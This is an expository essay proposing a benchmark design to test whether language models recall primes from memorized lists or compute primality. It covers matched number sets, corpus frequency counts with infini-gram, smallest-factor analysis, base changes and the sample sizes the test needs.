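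Four-digit multiplication has 81 million possible pairs, too many for a stored table. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models 1,000 such problems after ten solved examples, with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% right, Claude Opus 4.5 71.8% and GPT-5.2 33.2%. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers could not control how each provider ran its model or, for the two GPT models, force the response to begin with the answer. If GPT-5.5 did answer directly, it must have combined smaller pieces internally rather than recalled whole problems, though those pieces may include memorized products.

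Weaker models' errors give some idea of what those pieces are. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications, with at most ten tokens per answer. Accuracy generally fell as the number of carries rose. This fits computation, but memorization could also help explain it, because products without carries, such as 40 × 22, often involve round and familiar numbers.

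More surprisingly, when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was odd or even as it should have been 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The last digits of the two numbers don't determine whether the tens digit is odd or even, so the model must have used more than a last-digit rule. Two other Qwen models showed a weaker pattern, at 68 to 70%, while Llama and Gemma models stayed at chance. Bolton and colleagues infer that the Qwen models track whether a digit is odd or even separately from its exact value, but they did not look inside the models to confirm it.

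Solving new problems in one pass does not show that a model follows the method taught in school. Overlapping rules like those that Nikankin and colleagues found would also produce correct answers, at least for numbers of a familiar size. None of these single-pass studies tested primality. A model that can multiply four-digit numbers internally might also be able to do a few divisions in one pass, but to determine by trial division whether 10,403 is prime, it would need to test all 26 primes up to 101.

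## How can a test separate recalled primes from computed ones?

The test needs primes that probably appeared in lists of primes in the model's training data, primes that probably didn't, and composites that look just as likely to be prime. No one appears to have published such a test, so the design below is a proposal, though most of its parts come from published work. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, describes two of the ideas behind it: testing a model on larger numbers than it trained on, and changing the details of a task without making it harder.

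### Choosing and matching the numbers

The test sorts numbers into four groups, by whether they are frequent or rare in the pretraining corpus and whether they are prime or hard composites.

Six-digit numbers suit the design. There are 68,906 six-digit primes and roughly 40,000 six-digit composites with no prime factor below 100. Each of these composites is the product of exactly two primes, because the smallest product of three primes above 100 is 101 × 101 × 101, which is more than a million. The composites in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* were similar, but had four or five digits and no prime factors below 30.

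The researcher then matches numbers across the cells for length, last digit and digit sum. Rules based on the last digit or the digit sum then treat all the matched numbers alike. One matched set could be:

| | Prime | Hard composite |
|---|---|---|
| Within the range of the first 10,000 primes | 104,473 | 104,653 = 229 × 457 |
| Just beyond that range | 104,743 | 105,463 = 263 × 401 |

All four numbers end in 3, and the digits of each add up to 19. The two primes also have the same digits. Only a count can show whether the numbers in the top row are more frequent in a given corpus.

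Numbers of the same length can differ in difficulty. Trial division needs 65 primes to test 100,003 but 168 to test 999,983, so matched numbers should also be close in size. They should also split into tokens the same way, since *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* lists tokenization alongside corpus frequency as something that comparisons of numerical answers have to control for. Using six-digit numbers also helps here, because a tokenizer that groups digits in threes splits each one into two full groups, whichever end it starts from.

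Half of the questions should be "Is this number prime?" and half should be "Is this number composite?" Otherwise, a tendency to say "yes" would look the same as a tendency to say "prime".

### What each method predicts

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, that each method would give if the model used only that method, assuming it has stored all the frequent primes and none of the rare ones.

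| Method | Frequent primes | Frequent hard composites | Rare primes | Rare hard composites | Balanced accuracy, frequent | Balanced accuracy, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List recall, otherwise "composite" | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Surface rule | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Always "prime" | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Always "composite" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
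| Trial division | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last two columns are the most useful for telling the methods apart. Recall produces a large gap between frequent and rare numbers, and only trial division does better than 50% on the rare ones. No single cell is enough to identify the method, because in each cell at least three of the five methods predict 100%.

The surface rule and the constant answer "prime" have identical rows because every composite in the test passes the surface rule. Adding a few easy composites, such as 104,745, would separate the two, because a model that checks last digits would reject them.

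The test can't separate recall from computation if every number lies within the range of a list of primes the model has memorized. The list then identifies the composites as well as the primes, so recall also predicts 100% in all four cells. Recent benchmarks still include such numbers. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) gives the factorization of 8,191 as an example of a hard question, but a model could easily answer it from memory because 8,191 is a famous Mersenne prime and only the 1,028th prime overall.

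A model may recall even six-digit primes, because some websites list the first million primes, which run to 15,485,863. High accuracy in all four cells would therefore be convincing evidence of computation only if the corpus contained no such list, or if the model also passed the checks below.

### Counting a number in a corpus

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that counts how often any string of tokens appears in a very large corpus. The engine sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, which places all occurrences of a string next to each other. It then finds the first and last occurrences in the sorted list and gets the count from the distance between them. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

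According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the public service has indexes for the Pile, the OLMo 2 pretraining mix and the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 chat model. The chat model's index is about 35 billion tokens larger than the pretraining mix, presumably because it includes text from later training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, used infini-gram counts to exclude test sentences that occurred in the training data of any model they tested. A researcher could exclude numbers in the same way.

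Numbers are harder to count in training data than words. The OLMo 2 index uses Llama 2's tokenizer, which gives each digit its own token, so a search for 10463 also finds the beginning of 104637. The engine also treats the query as the start of a word, so it can miss the number after a dollar sign or a bracket. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) searched for each number with a space on both sides. This excludes longer numbers, but also numbers followed by a comma or full stop, as in many lists of primes. "10,463" must be searched for separately because it is a different string from "10463".

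A newer version of the engine avoids the problem with tokens. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, index the raw bytes of the text, so a query can start and end at any character. If $c(s)$ is the count for string $s$, the number of times that $n$ occurs without another digit on either side is:

$$c(n)-\sum_{d=0}^{9}c(dn)-\sum_{d=0}^{9}c(nd)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}\sum_{e=0}^{9}c(dne)$$

Here $dn$ means the digit $d$ written directly before $n$. The first two sums remove cases where $n$ ends or begins a longer number, and the last adds back the cases that both removed. Each number takes 121 searches. Xu and colleagues report that short queries take at most 0.4 seconds, so counting 2,000 numbers would take up to about 27 hours if the searches ran one at a time. The spelling with a comma needs a similar calculation that also removes longer numbers such as 10,463,201. infini-gram mini's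 *API Endpoint* lists indexes for the Pile, the web collection DCLM-baseline and seven monthly web crawls from 2025.

How often a number appears in the training text is only weak evidence of whether a model has memorized that it is prime. For example, 10463 is also a postal code in the Bronx, and a model can't learn from an address there that the number is prime. The researcher therefore also needs to count how often the text links the number to primality.

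One way is to search for the number near the word "prime", and infini-gram can count two strings that occur up to 1,000 tokens apart. But when one of the strings has more than 50,000 matches, as "prime" surely does, infini-gram estimates the count from a random sample of documents, so it can return zero for a pair that does occur. Users can raise this limit to 500,000 on the public service, and infini-gram's *Python Package*, which runs on the user's own machine, has no fixed limit.

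A long list of primes may also contain the word "prime" only in its heading. With one token per digit, 1,000 tokens cover only about 140 entries of a list of five-digit primes. Searching for two consecutive primes side by side, such as "10459, 10463", finds such lists wherever the heading is. The search should repeat this with spaces and line breaks between the numbers. (A looser search for the two numbers near each other would also find lists of Bronx postal codes.)

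The test should use the count linking a prime with primality to classify it as frequent or rare. It should use the total count to choose composites that are about as common in ordinary text as the primes, so that a model can't succeed just by calling familiar numbers prime.

Standard checks for leaked test questions won't find numbers like these. Xu and colleagues looked for 50-character pieces of each question, but "Is 10463 a prime number?" has only 24 characters.

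### Long random numbers

A researcher who wants numbers that no model can have stored could pick long ones at random. There are 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> fifteen-digit integers. Suppose that a corpus contains 10<sup>10</sup> fifteen-digit numbers, counting repeats. The average number of occurrences per integer is:

$$\frac{10^{10}}{9\times10^{14}}\approx 0.00001$$

The assumption is generous, because with one token per digit, these numbers would make up about 3% of the OLMo 2 pretraining mix. The result doesn't depend on how unevenly the numbers appear in the corpus, as long as the researcher picks numbers at random.

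The figure is higher for primes, because only about 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> fifteen-digit numbers are prime. But even if all 10<sup>10</sup> numbers in the corpus were prime, a random fifteen-digit prime would occur 0.0004 times on average.

The next table repeats the calculation for other lengths, assuming the corpus contains 10<sup>10</sup> numbers of each length. The last column gives the largest number of divisors that trial division could need to try.

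| Digits | Integers of this length | Average occurrences per integer | Primes to divide by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 × 10<sup>5</sup> | 11,000 | 168 |
| 8 | 9 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 110 | 1,229 |
| 10 | 9 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 1.1 | 9,592 |
| 12 | 9 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 0.01 | 78,498 |
| 15 | 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.00001 | nearly 2 million |

Numbers long enough to be almost certainly absent from a model's training data are too large to check by trial division without a computer. Failure on fifteen-digit primes therefore can't distinguish a model that is unable to test divisors from one that does so perfectly well for numbers up to a million.

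### Separating rarity from difficulty

The main flaw in rare-number tests is that rare numbers are usually longer, and longer numbers are harder to test for primality. Ni describes numbers with many digits as vastly underrepresented in pretraining text, so a simple comparison of common and rare numbers largely compares short numbers with long ones. Accuracy would be lower on the rare numbers whether the model recalled its answers or computed them imperfectly.

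The best test compares numbers that appear often in the training corpus with rarer ones of the same length and similar size. A natural place to do this is the end of a popular list, such as the first 10,000 primes, which ends at 104,729. The list includes 408 six-digit primes, and the next 408 primes run from 104,743 to around 109,500. Trial division needs between 65 and 67 primes for any number in either group, so the difficulty hardly changes. If a model computes its answers, its accuracy on primes should be about the same on both sides of 104,729. If it recalls the list and otherwise answers "composite", its accuracy on primes should drop sharply just above 104,729. Longer lists in the corpus would soften the drop, so the researcher should first confirm that primes above 104,729 appear less often in the corpus.

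Another reply is to look at which composites the model gets wrong. Since trial division stops at the first divisor, a composite with a small factor takes fewer steps. Suppose that a model has a 98% chance of continuing correctly at each step, and otherwise gives up and answers "prime". Its accuracy on composites whose smallest factor is the $k$-th prime is:

$$P(\text{correct})=0.98^{k}$$

If the model divides by each prime in turn and each division is 98% reliable, its accuracy on composites should be 92% when the smallest factor is 7, 59% when it is 101 and 36% when it is 229. A surface rule that checks only a few small primes would instead make accuracy drop suddenly at the first prime it doesn't check. If the model recalls which numbers are composite, its accuracy should follow their frequency in the corpus and not depend on their smallest factor. This analysis needs extra composites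 with smallest factors from 7 upwards, because the four main cells contain only hard ones.

A gradual decline would be good evidence of trial division, but the lack of one wouldn't prove recall. Mehta and colleagues built a network that tests all its divisors at once, so it finds large factors as quickly as small ones. Other methods don't look for factors. Fermat's test, for example, raises a number to a high power and checks the remainder. To establish recall, a test must therefore also show that accuracy rises with frequency among numbers with similar factors.

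Lee and Kim used a related argument to show that their network did not work like a sieve. They trained it on numbers up to 100,000, where every composite has a prime factor no larger than 316, and tested it on numbers up to 3 million, where that limit rises to 1,732. Performance did not fall much, although a network that had learned to test particular divisors should have missed many composites whose prime factors are all above 316.

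### Checks on the answers

The simplest addition to the test is to ask for a factor. A model that calls 104,653 composite only because it is missing from a stored list of primes can't get the factors 229 and 457 from that list. Anyone can check a factor with one division, and a lucky guess is very unlikely. The researcher should also ask about both true and false divisors, such as whether 229 divides 104,653 and whether it divides 104,473, so that a model can't do well by always answering "no". A model could still recall a correct factor if the product is well known, so the test should include few well-known composites.

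Composite numbers that look like famous primes can test whether a model is recalling primes from a general impression. For example, 1,891 has the same digits as the Mersenne prime 8,191 but equals 31 × 61, and 9,179 has the same digits as 7,919, the thousandth prime, but equals 67 × 137.

The five lookalikes listed by Rahman and Mishra, all of the form 2<sup>p</sup> − 1, would also suit a smallest-factor analysis:

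| Lookalike | Smallest prime factor |
|---|---|
| 2<sup>27</sup> − 1 | 7 |
| 2<sup>11</sup> − 1 | 23 |
| 2<sup>23</sup> − 1 | 47 |
| 2<sup>37</sup> − 1 | 223 |
| 2<sup>29</sup> − 1 | 233 |

A model that tries divisors in order should find 2<sup>27</sup> − 1 easiest to reject as a prime, because it is divisible by 7. The test should present each number both in exponent notation and in ordinary digits. If the model calls 2<sup>29</sup> − 1 prime but rejects 536,870,911, which is the same number, the notation caused the error.

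Writing a number in words or another base should also weaken recall, since few texts list "one hundred and four thousand seven hundred and forty-three" as a prime. A model that can write out steps can convert the number back to digits, so this check works best when the model must answer in a single pass.

Changing the base also disrupts shortcuts based on a number's written digits. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) reports that a transformer trained on numbers in base 10 found the greatest common divisor of 84.7% of number pairs. It had mostly learned to recognize divisors from the last two digits, and changing the base changed which divisors it learned. In base 10, the last digit of 10,465 shows that it is divisible by 5, but in base 9 the same number is written 15317, and its last digit doesn't show this. Since GPT-4 struggled even to add in base 9, the test also needs a control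 question to check whether the model can read the number. Otherwise, a failure could come from misreading the number rather than from being unable to tell whether it is prime.

### Training a model without the lists

The strongest check is to train two otherwise identical models, one on the full corpus and one on the corpus without the documents that contain runs of consecutive primes. Liu and colleagues point out that infini-gram can find every document that contains a given string, which lets developers remove those documents from the corpus. Developers can then subtract the removed documents from the index without rebuilding it.

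Removing text from the training data is hard to get right. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes models that completed passages word for word after researchers had filtered those passages from the training data. Some of the passages followed simple patterns that a model could continue without having memorized them. A list of primes has no such pattern, but pieces of it could remain in shorter lists, solved exercises or program output.

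Adding primes to the corpus may be easier than removing them. After removing the lists it could find, the researcher could choose half of the six-digit primes (34,453) at random, add lists of them to the corpus, and leave out the other half. Because the choice is random, both halves have the same average size, difficulty and frequency in ordinary text. If the model does better on the listed half, the lists are the reason.

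Huang and colleagues did something similar when they added invented tasks to text from the public Dolma corpus. To keep the tasks' frequencies realistic, they used infini-gram to estimate how often ordinary text contains additions of two numbers below 100. The same approach would work for lists of primes but require far more resources than asking an existing model 2,000 questions.

If a newly trained model failed on every prime left out of its training data, the result would be hard to interpret, because a larger model might still learn to test whether such numbers are prime. Lowry-Duda calls small transformers "one-sided oracles" because their success shows that the input contains enough information for the task, but their failure could come from too little data or too small a model.

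### How many numbers the test needs

With 500 numbers in a cell and an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{500}}\approx 0.044$$

The margin is smaller when accuracy is close to 0 or 100%; at 95%, it is about 2 points. The difference between two cells is less precise because both accuracies are uncertain. At 50% accuracy, its margin is about 6 points, and the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 9 points. The difference in balanced accuracy between frequent and rare numbers, which uses all 2,000 numbers, has a margin of about 4 points.

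Rahman's 25 primality questions would give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points for a single system. Asking each question several times wouldn't help much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of numbers. The comparison around 104,729 has at most 408 primes on the listed side, for a margin of about 5 points. That is enough to detect the collapse in accuracy expected from pure list recall, but not a slight preference for listed primes.

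### Closed corpora, later training and mixed strategies

Outside researchers can't count how often a number appears in private training text, so some studies use a public corpus instead. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* used counts from Dolma for models with undisclosed training data, on the grounds that large corpora probably overlap a lot. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) did the same for Llama and Qwen models, though how much their training data overlapped with Dolma was unknown.

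Using a public corpus to estimate how often a number or word appears in a private one is reasonable for small numbers and common words, whose frequencies should be similar in any large sample of web text. It is much riskier for six-digit primes. A single file of the first million primes adds all 68,906 of them to a corpus, and the researcher can't know whether a private corpus includes such a file. For closed models, only long random numbers can safely be assumed to be unseen, but failures on those numbers are the least informative.

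Training after the main pretraining stage can also remove the difference between frequent and rare numbers. Developers can generate any number of questions about primes and label them with a short program, and a few million would cover most six-digit numbers. The pretraining text may also contain generated problems. The Pile includes about 1.9 million documents from the DM Mathematics dataset, some of which ask whether a number is prime. A search for lists of primes would miss these questions, so the count has to include them.

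Later training may also change how frequency affects a model's answers. In one test from *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, a model had to give each of two colours a probability that matched the stated number of marbles. In the untuned version of Gemma 2 27B, a larger difference in frequency between the two numbers correlated with worse probabilities (0.61), but in the chat version it correlated with better ones (−0.55). In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation stayed positive, at 0.68 before tuning and 0.57 after. A test of whether models recall or compute primes should therefore include both the untuned and chat versions of a model where both are public.

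A model may combine several methods, which is the hardest problem for a test to handle. It might recall famous primes, reject numbers by their last digit, try a few small divisors and guess the rest. A model that has memorized the list of primes but answers "prime" whenever it is uncertain would score 100% on primes and 0% on hard composites. A model using only a surface rule would get the same scores, so they would not reveal the recall.

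With open weights, a researcher can compare the probability of "prime" for 104,473 with that for its matched composite, 104,653. If the listed prime in each pair consistently gets the higher probability, and the difference disappears for matched pairs beyond the list, the model has stored something about the list, even if its yes-or-no answers don't show it.

A score of 75% on rare primes could mean that the model always gets the same three quarters of them right, or that it has a 75% chance of getting each one right. Asking about each number 20 times would distinguish these cases. Results that stay fixed for each number suggest stored answers or a rule that works only for some numbers, while results that vary for every number suggest guessing or a procedure that sometimes fails.
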